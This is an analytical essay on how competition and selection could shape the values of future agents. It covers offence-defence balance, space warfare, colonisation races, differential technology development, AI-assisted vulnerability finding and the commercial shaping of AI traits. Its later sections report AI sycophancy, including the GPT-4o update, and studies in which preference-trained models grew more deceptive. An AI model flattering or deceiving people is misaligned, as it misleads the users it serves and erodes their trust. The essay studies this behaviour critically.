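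Aggressors with property of their own bear the levy too, so it doesn't by itself put peaceful agents at a disadvantage. The larger effect is on what aggressors gain. When r is low, agents that attack their neighbours grow at the neighbours' expense, and their values spread. When r is high, they waste resources on attacks while peaceful rivals invest theirs. A high r therefore disfavours aggression, but it doesn't favour kindness, because well-defended agents who give nothing away are as safe as generous ones and have more left to invest.

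The formula also assumes that the attacker uses up its forces on one target. Suppose instead that an army survives its victories and can attack ten neighbours in turn, each with property worth v. It stands to gain 10v, so each neighbour has to spend 10v/r to deter it, which is everything they own when r = 10. If the ten share one force that can reach any of them in time, they need to spend only v in total, or a tenth of each neighbour's property. Strong defence therefore works much better for peaceful agents that can rely on one another.

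Some attackers want more than the property. An agent with power-maximising values might count a conquest as worth 2v, which doubles the levy.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that a shift towards defence can leave states worse off. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest arsenals keep the peace. They do worst when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less wasteful. Conquest still transfers the world to whoever is best at conquering, however, so the result gives little reason to expect good values to survive.

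Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter as much as the balance itself. Townsend argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that governments wrongly believe attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit, and that this belief drives an arms race. States might reassure each other by buying only defensive weapons, but Blagden (2021) notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that some theorists of international relations consider this hopeless, since aggressors have reason to hide their intentions. Scholars also disagree about whether the balance has much effect on how often wars occur.

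### When both sides spend more

The ratio r can vary for the same weapon. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. AI makes this question more pressing because software is cheap to copy, so both sides could greatly expand their efforts.

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can try to break through at several points along a front, and each point has room for only a limited number of troops to be used effectively. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Suppose there are ten points with room for ten brigades each, and each defending brigade can stop two attacking ones. With ten brigades on each side, the attacker sends all ten against a single defending brigade, and eight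 get through. With 20 or 30 on each side, 12 get through. With 40, eight get through. With 50, none do, because the five defending brigades at each point can stop the ten attacking brigades that fit there.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term "offensive-then-defensive scaling" for cases where adding forces on both sides first helps the attacker exploit gaps and later helps the defender close them. In 1940, German forces went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications along part of the eastern border. France had not extended the line along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had twice the resources.

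The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every route. A ship defending itself against missiles probably can't. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it targets, an average of two missiles get through when both sides fire ten, and 20 get through when both fire 100. The defender can't add enough interceptors to block every route, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe say this is far from certain.

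### Software and disease

They apply the same reasoning to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds some of them at random.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better AI tools help both sides find more software flaws, which moves both down the table, so the tools may help attackers for a while before they help defenders. Two sides using AI tools might also find the same flaws more often than human searchers would, which favours the defender. If each side finds ten flaws and the defender fixes all ten of its own, the attacker has two left to use when eight are shared, compared with nine when only one is shared. In the long run, defenders win only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

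By 2026, attackers and defenders were both using AI to search for software flaws, and AI agents could carry out much of an intrusion without expert help. It isn't clear which side has gained more overall, and the answer probably differs between victims. A large software company can search its own code with the best models and repair it within days. A small hospital may run old software for months after a repair is available, and attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. Attacks then take a larger share of what small organisations have than of what large ones have, so selection favours larger organisations.

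Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, and these attacks look harder to defend against. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few, while an attacker can choose among many. Protecting people also takes longer than patching software, because even a vaccine that AI designs in a day has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. The evidence on AI's effect is thinner than for software, because researchers can't stage a real attack as a test and have to infer the danger from how much AI helps people with separate parts of the work.

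Some defences work whatever the pathogen is. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, any mix of clean air, masks and distance that cuts transmission by more than two-thirds will make the outbreak shrink. Such measures come close to covering every route of attack at once, at least for airborne disease, which is one reason to build protective tools before anyone needs them.

### War between galaxies

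Over very long periods, the balance between offence and defence that matters most may be the one in space. In the debate on Carlsmith's talk, one commenter gave defence perhaps an 80% chance of having the advantage there, and so put the expected loss from leaving power-maximisers alone at about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win. The 20% figure also assumes that a defensive advantage would protect everything, including places that nobody yet holds.

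Millidge, who also argued that competition can produce kindness, makes the fullest case that defence has the advantage in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagines two equally advanced civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. He assumes known physics, which rules out faster-than-light travel, and considers which weapons could cross that distance.

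A laser beam arrives without warning, since nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker can hit only things whose position it can predict five million years ahead. Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light can correct their course, but a network of sensors could detect them and alert the rest of the galaxy.

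An invasion fleet has a different problem because it has to slow down when it arrives. It must carry fuel for braking, and the launch has to accelerate that fuel too, as *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains. If the ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and their engines expel exhaust at half that speed, the rocket equation implies that each tonne that arrives requires about 7.4 tonnes at launch. At a fifth of the speed of light, with the same engines, it requires about 58 tonnes.

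Millidge concludes that such a war would last millions of years and use up more of the attacker's resources than it could recover from what remained of the other galaxy. He makes exceptions for attackers driven by hatred or ideology, and for surprise attacks on young civilisations that haven't prepared. The second exception is serious because every civilisation is young at some point.

An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to Millidge's essay. The largest is that the essay's treatment of diffraction, the spreading of a beam as it travels, is wrong by ten orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, an infrared laser would need a transmitter about 80 million kilometres wide, half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to hit a target 300 kilometres wide in Andromeda. Such difficulties make attack harder, while another objection weakens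 the defence. Millidge suggests sheltering behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would focus light instead of blocking it. According to the review, his main conclusion may still hold.

Defence could also mean giving up a lot of resources even if nobody builds a weapon. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be too large to dodge an attack. Owners who chose structures that can dodge would be safer but might, for example, collect 30% less energy.

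Distance gives much less protection at the start, when rivals share one solar system. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who warns that giant beam weapons could strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Distances in the outer solar system and beyond are too great for such fast strikes. An aggressor might therefore defeat its rivals within the solar system and later gain the protection that distance gives to whoever controls a galaxy.

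Some weapons might let an attacker destroy territory but not gain it. One possible example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a region of space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The commenter who favoured defence put the chance that some agent could cause this at around 40%. With such a weapon, a small group could threaten everyone.

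Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that with enough independent civilisations, someone will almost inevitably cause a disaster of this kind unless a very widespread government prevents it. If each of a million civilisations had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in a given century, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. A commenter on the post objected that civilisations could defend themselves against most such threats, including self-replicating machines, and that the others depend on doubtful physics. Stone's argument needs only one threat that is both possible and unstoppable, but nobody knows whether one exists.

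### Racing for what nobody owns

Perfect defence would prevent wars over stars that somebody already holds, but it wouldn't slow a race for unclaimed ones. It may even make the race more wasteful, because arriving first is more valuable when nobody can take the star away later. Suppose two agents compete for a star worth 100, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of their combined spending. In equilibrium, each spends 25. If the winner had an even chance of losing the star later, the prize would be worth only 50, and each would spend 12.5.

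In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out where such a race might lead. In his model, colonists land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards new oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, and whoever lands first keeps it. He ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend, so conquest doesn't affect the result.

Colonists can choose how long to stay, how far to send their seeds, and how fast and tough to make them. Their expected number of successful descendants, when oases are still empty, is

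G = R/(CA)

where R is the resources they have built up, C is the cost of each seed and A is the number of seeds they must launch for one to survive the flight. If G is above 1, colonists can afford to leave a little earlier or travel a little faster and still replace themselves. Those who do so pull ahead and claim the next oases. This continues until G falls to exactly 1 at the frontier, where any further increase in speed would make the line die out.

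Suppose a colony starts with one unit of resources and doubles it every ten years. Each seed takes one unit to make, and one in 1,000 survives the flight. After 100 years, the colony can launch about 1,000 seeds and expect one to succeed. If it waited another ten years, it could expect two successes, but its descendants would fall ten years further behind with every generation. After 100 generations, they would arrive 1,000 years late. The colonies that spread fastest would therefore put all their resources into seeds, even though they would lose 999 of every 1,000.

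They would also sacrifice a lot for toughness. If one seed in a trillion survives and the risk is the same throughout the flight, a seed that is twice as tough has a one-in-a-million chance. A million of the tougher seeds would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take too long to exploit. Those who fall behind want to catch up with the frontier and have little interest in building a lasting civilisation where they are. He suggests that such a wave could have passed our part of the galaxy long ago and missed the solar system.

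These conclusions assume that colonists' values vary enough for selection to act on them, that colonies are free to follow those values, that the race lasts for many generations, and that technology stays the same throughout. Hanson says he hasn't properly considered slower waves of colonists with different values, who might settle what the first wave left behind. Shulman's patient Eudaimonians would be one such group if they fell behind, though Shulman thinks they could nearly keep up.

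In a 1998 exchange with Hanson, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but agreed that it would take a model to settle the question.

The number of generations is easier to question. *Space races* points out that selection has many chances to act on Hanson's colonists because they make many short journeys, and that a few very long journeys would give it far fewer. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system could supply enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. With a single launch, most of the selection would happen beforehand, in the competition over who launches and when. People who wanted to think carefully before launching could lose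 that competition to people who didn't.

Agreements could prevent much of this waste. Hanson (2008) argues that the character of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They might, for instance, divide up the unclaimed stars before anyone leaves. But if one party broke the agreement and reached another's stars first, strong defence would protect the cheat. So the parties would have to verify each probe before launch, or keep enough power near home to stop any that broke the rules.

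### Tyrants behind strong walls

Technology that stops armies from conquering peaceful societies also stops them from liberating oppressed ones. Suppose a cruel regime controls 5% of the world's resources and spends a fifth of them on defence. At r = 10, its opponents would need 10% of the world's resources to defeat it. At r = 100, they would need 100%. In space, a regime could fill a galaxy with suffering minds, and everyone else might be unable to stop it.

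One reply is that technology that makes it easy to free an oppressed society also makes it easy to enslave a free one, and the strongest power won't necessarily be humane. Strong defence at least lets decent societies survive alongside cruel ones. This reply is less persuasive to someone who thinks preventing terrible suffering matters far more than preserving happy lives. They could reasonably accept a greater risk of conquest to keep rescue possible.

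It also matters whom the technology defends. A missile shield protects a ruler along with the population, but encryption and a safe way to leave can protect people from the ruler. Technology that defends individuals as well as states would answer part of the objection. It would help digital minds much less, because whoever owns the hardware can read, copy or delete them.

Outsiders can try to change a cruel regime through persuasion or by refusing to trade, neither of which requires overcoming its defences. But a boycott has little effect on a regime that needs nothing from abroad, and a regime that controls a whole galaxy might need nothing. The best opportunity to prevent permanent cruelty probably comes before settlement, while the future colonists still depend on others for launch sites, materials or permission. The people who provide these could insist on protections for everyone the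 colonists later create, and on machinery in the probes to enforce them. Once the colony can defend itself, they would have no way to add protections they had left out.

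## Can protective and coordinating tools be developed first?

The order in which technologies arrive can determine whom they help. Strong defences help peaceful agents if they arrive before aggressors have taken most of the available resources, but after that they protect the aggressors' gains. Tools for reaching agreements are also more useful before an arms race than after one.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. He suggested slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He later argued that if research continues, people will probably develop every important technology eventually. In that case, banning a weapon might only delay it, but the delay is valuable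 if a defence arrives in the meantime.

The Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, tried something similar long before the idea had a name. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how they tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

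### From a principle to a programme

Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into advice for governments, companies and charitable funders. They start with a technology that increases some risk and look for others that reduce it. A safety technology makes the risky technology less harmful, a defensive technology limits the damage it can do, and a substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. For a coal-fired power station, these might be carbon-capture equipment, a sea wall and a solar farm. They took low-emission energy as their model, and they see the approach as an addition to ordinary regulation.

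Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced a related programme called "d/acc" in 2023. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Haig, *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*). Buterin favours defences that people can use without relying on a central authority, which partly answers the worry that strong defences could also protect tyrants.

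Buterin returned to the subject in a January 2025 essay. According to ChainCatcher's summary, *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm, and building a "soft pause" into industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. The second proposal fits awkwardly with the rest, because whoever controlled the switch would have enormous central power.

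Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the principle to uses of AI. Forethought, a research organisation, wants to speed up three groups of tools:

- forecasting, fact-checking and other tools that help people see dangers coming
- tools that negotiate agreements, verify treaties or monitor dangerous activity without exposing private information
- tools aimed at particular risks, such as automated AI safety research, better information security and screening for dangerous pathogens.

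Companies will build many of these tools anyway. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. Obviously profitable ones might arrive only weeks or months sooner, but those that are harder to imagine or sell might arrive many months or even years sooner. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against.

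Developers can gain those months by collecting specialised training data, writing tests that measure progress on a task, improving the software around an existing model, or persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for protective work. When people don't trust a tool or don't know how to use it, a better interface may help more than a better model. Forethought thinks that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications.

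### What makes a tool worth speeding up?

A funder could ask whether a tool helps protectors more than aggressors, whether it would be developed in time without their funding, and whether people will adopt it where it matters. By these criteria, an AI system that searches software for security flaws and an automated treaty inspector have different strengths.

Attackers can also use a tool that finds software flaws, so it favours defenders only if they get it early enough and repair the flaws quickly. Software companies and their customers will pay for such tools, so a charity that funded another one would probably change little. Paying for repairs could do more, because volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on. Small organisations often install repairs late, so adoption is also uneven.

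An AI system could inspect a rival's data centres and report only whether the rival is keeping an agreement. Forethought suggests such inspectors because governments might trust them not to leak secrets. They would help states that want to keep a treaty but fear that others will cheat. They could also help a small ruling group check that none of its members is plotting to leave. Few customers exist before a treaty does, so early funding could make the inspectors ready much sooner. The main difficulty is that every important rival must let them in, including those with something to hide.

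Charitable research money therefore seems better spent on the inspector, provided the funder also works on getting rival governments to accept it. For software security, paying for repairs would do more good.

### Giving defenders a head start

The largest test of this approach so far began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to major technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

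Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits, which mostly help people find flaws, were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, which help maintainers deal with them.

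In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its AI cyber defence programme. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so these organisations' head start might last roughly that long. In the same week, an American executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. That is short compared with the 90 days that software makers conventionally get to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it.

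By October, the special arrangement had become a standing program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals, while the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. Johnson's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI also offers its technology to defenders.

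Some funding goes to defenders who could not otherwise afford the tools. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* describes credits of up to $100,000 for smaller American government bodies, and possibly more for those that oversee power, water or transit. At $100,000 each, the $15 million would cover 150 government bodies.

### Thousands of flaws, far fewer repairs

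Defenders quickly found more flaws than they could handle. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model.

Open-source projects fixed flaws more slowly. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in over 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using a publicly available model to scan and repair their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

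Better scanning may not help if maintainers are already repairing flaws as fast as they can. Suppose a set of programs contains 1,200 serious flaws, defenders get a model nine months before attackers do, and maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month. When attackers get the model, 300 flaws will remain. A scanner that finds all 1,200 on the first day doesn't change this if maintainers already had enough reports to keep them busy. Doubling repairs to 200 a month would fix all the flaws in six months.

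Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the ledger for the security company VulnCheck, compared two recent versions of it in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
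| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Garrity calls this a "staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the whole project resulted in 217 repairs. That must be too low, because Mozilla alone fixed more, and Garrity himself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. But even if the true number of open-source repairs is several times higher than the ledger suggests, most of the findings are still unrepaired.

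He also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and he doubts that the discoveries were as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. The low figure could mean that attackers had little use for the flaws, or that defenders repaired them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

To deal with the backlog, Anthropic stopped checking every report itself. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings directly to maintainers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from 48 projects. Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports or known problems, and one was invalid.

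The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. According to Garrity, they judged 19 of 34 published reports not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. One project's results are too few to show how accurate the scanner is, but its maintainers had to check the reports. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which leaves out many of those who most need help.

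Nobody has shown that any of this reduced successful attacks, which would require estimating how many would have happened without the head start. Anthropic said in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The record supports giving defenders early access, because it has made Firefox and many other programs safer, but early access helps much less when people can't use it before the head start ends.

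### Repairs that help attackers

Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that each published fix gives attackers "a complete blueprint" to work from. Users who update within hours are safer, but those who wait six months may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. Automatic updates would reduce this problem, but they are hard to use on machinery that can't simply restart, such as the controls of a power station.

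The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) argues that the real limit is how fast organisations can change the systems they run, whatever their budget or access to AI. War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* is more pessimistic, arguing that defensive AI can't close the gap in time and that restricting access leaves everyone outside the chosen group exposed. Both are opinion pieces from early in the project, but slow repairs since then support their concern about adoption. Wider access would help some excluded defenders but also make it easier for attackers to get in.

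Restricted access also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender. A firm given early access can advertise safer products than a competitor that had to wait, and gain customers for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Published criteria and an outside body to apply them would reduce this advantage. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run such projects.

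Coordinating tools can also help aggressors. Forethought warns that they could help small groups seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to threaten others. Commitment tools could also bind humanity to choices it later regrets. A funder can reduce these dangers by supporting verification tools before commitment tools. When an inspection finds a violation, people can still decide how to respond, whereas a program that retaliates automatically can start a war over a false alarm.

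### Can anyone predict which tools will protect?

Defences often come from the dangerous technology itself. Researchers may need to study a virus to make a vaccine, and the best tools for finding software flaws today are general AI models that can also carry out attacks. Blocking the early work might have prevented the defences as well as the danger.

Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach requires foresight, but they think foresight is sometimes possible. They add that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread, when its effects are clearer. For example, solar panels are useful even though coal came first. This argument works for harms that build up gradually, but it is much weaker for a technology that could cause an irreversible catastrophe the first time someone uses it.

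Money is another difficulty. Anthropic's $4 million in donations is tiny compared with the roughly $500 billion it estimates cybercrime costs the world each year, and commercial demand will shape most AI tools whatever charities prefer. Forethought replies that markets have gaps and take time to fill them. The tools most worth funding are those that benefit people who won't pay for them, such as everyone who would be spared a war. Law can also create demand. If companies were liable for harm from flaws they neglected, they would have reason to fund the repairs.

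### Does this speed up the danger too?

Work on protective tools can make AI in general more capable. Data collected to automate safety research could also help automate other AI research. Customers who try a defensive tool with free credits may later pay for it, and that revenue would help fund the next, more dangerous model.

The effect depends on how much each side gains. Suppose attackers will have some capability in 12 months and the defence against it will be ready in 18. That leaves six months of danger. The table shows how different projects would change that gap.

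| Effect of the project | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Months of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |
| Defence 4 months sooner, attack 1 month sooner | Month 11 | Month 14 | 3 |
| Both 4 months sooner | Month 8 | Month 14 | 6 |
| Defence 1 month sooner, attack 2 months sooner | Month 10 | Month 17 | 7 |

A project can therefore be worthwhile even if it helps attackers a little. But speeding up everything equally doesn't shorten the dangerous period, and it leaves less time to prepare. Funders should prefer work that is hard to reuse, such as repairing old software or negotiating the rules for inspections, over work that improves the underlying models.

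Delaying a dangerous technology would shorten the dangerous period just as well as speeding up protection. Forethought concentrates on protection because one group can often speed it up alone, while delay may require many rivals to agree. That is a good reason for a small charity to start with protective tools, but a weaker one for a government or a leading AI company, which can do both.

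## How long will human customers shape the values of AI agents?

Commercial demand shapes most AI systems because developers keep, copy and improve the ones people pay for and drop the rest, much as breeders choose which animals to breed. A trait that attracts customers therefore spreads even if no developer cares about it.

Breeders often produce traits they didn't choose. People bred pugs for their flat faces and ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers might similarly produce AI agents with traits that nobody asked for, or ask for traits that harm the customers themselves.

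### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

Users' ratings helped cause this. OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which weakened its main signal, according to statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI went ahead because users had liked it in short trials. Users complained after using it for longer, so what developers select for depends partly on when they ask users for their opinion.

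Some users did want a model that flattered them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate its appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. OpenAI also says that feedback about what users liked in GPT-4o, its warmth and conversational style, shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

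### Do people prefer flattery?

Excessive agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, are common in AI models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

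The researchers then asked 800 people to talk to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives. One version of the AI treated the person's behaviour as justified, and the other treated it as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

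This compares flattery with condemnation, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In that study, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without labels. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, whereas those who preferred the challenging AI tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

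In a separate three-week study, people who used the sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A customer choosing between two chatbots can't see this effect, and may never connect their lower satisfaction with the chatbot.

Customers may want only so much flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It was right 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to flatter heavily. Nearly 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss politics or improve their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't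 rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the studies could have missed a small difference.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which flattery combined with great friendliness reduced trust because it seemed insincere. Consumers therefore seem to prefer agents about as agreeable as those already on sale, and to penalise blunter ones.

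### Training models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models directly on an audience's preferences. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

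The table shows that variant's results on new products, candidates and news stories. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
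| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

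The effect is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing it reports is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, and the sales gain paired with it came from a different training method. Most messages stayed honest. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check the facts, return a product or warn anyone else. The experiment therefore shows what audiences reward when they can't find out that they were misled.

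### Honest to whom?

Firms have better reasons than most consumers to pay for honest agents. A firm loses money if its accounting agent hides a shortfall, even if a manager may enjoy hearing that a project is going well. It can also lose money when its agents mislead customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misled about discounts for bereaved travellers.

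The evidence that firms pay more for honest AI is mostly indirect. eBay buyers paid more to sellers with long good records, which suggests that people will pay for reliability when they can recognise it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. But their experiments show that people can ask for truthfulness and still give lower ratings to the AI that provides more of it.

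A firm also wants its agents to be honest mainly with the firm itself. It may want an accounting agent that never distorts the truth and a sales agent that distorts it whenever doing so is safe. Business customers therefore select for loyalty to whoever pays. Outsiders benefit only if courts, reputation or inspection make deceiving them expensive for the firm.

### The break-even share

Even customers who reward good values can shape AI only while they account for enough of the spending. The human demand share is the fraction of spending on AI agents' services directed by what humans want. The rest might come from AI agents that buy services to pursue their own goals.

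As an illustration, suppose that a good trait, such as honesty towards third parties, earns an agent a premium p on sales where humans direct the spending. On all other sales, the trait costs it k. If h is the human demand share, the trait's average advantage is

hp − (1 − h)k

The trait spreads only if this is positive, which means that

h > k/(p + k)

If the premium is 10% and the cost is 2%, the trait spreads as long as humans direct more than a sixth of the spending.

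| Premium from humans (p) | Cost elsewhere (k) | Human demand share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 2% | 29% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 67% |

If customers prefer flattery, the premium p for candour can be negative, and no amount of human demand will help candour spread. But a mixture of customers could still favour candour. Suppose consumers direct a third of human spending and pay 5% less for a candid agent, while firms direct the rest and pay 10% more. The average premium is then 5%, and candour spreads if h is above 29%.

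The formula assumes that the same agents serve both kinds of customer. If agents specialise, honest ones could keep the human market while others take over the rest. Honesty would then survive, but its share of the economy would shrink with h, as with Bostrom's eudaemonic minority.

### How fast could the share fall?

The human demand share is probably close to 100% today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP, and most of the rest, such as factories and public services, also exists to meet human wants. AI agents already trade with one another, but the amount they trade doesn't measure non-human demand, because agents can buy on behalf of people, as they did in every purchase in Anthropic's Project Deal. Spending would fall outside the human share if, for example, an agent bought computing power to earn money for more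 computing power, and no person ever decided how to use the proceeds.

Suppose that non-human spending starts at 1% of the total and grows by 30% a year, while human-directed spending grows by 3%. The human-directed share would fall to a sixth of the total in about 27 years. If non-human spending doubled every year instead, this would take about nine years.

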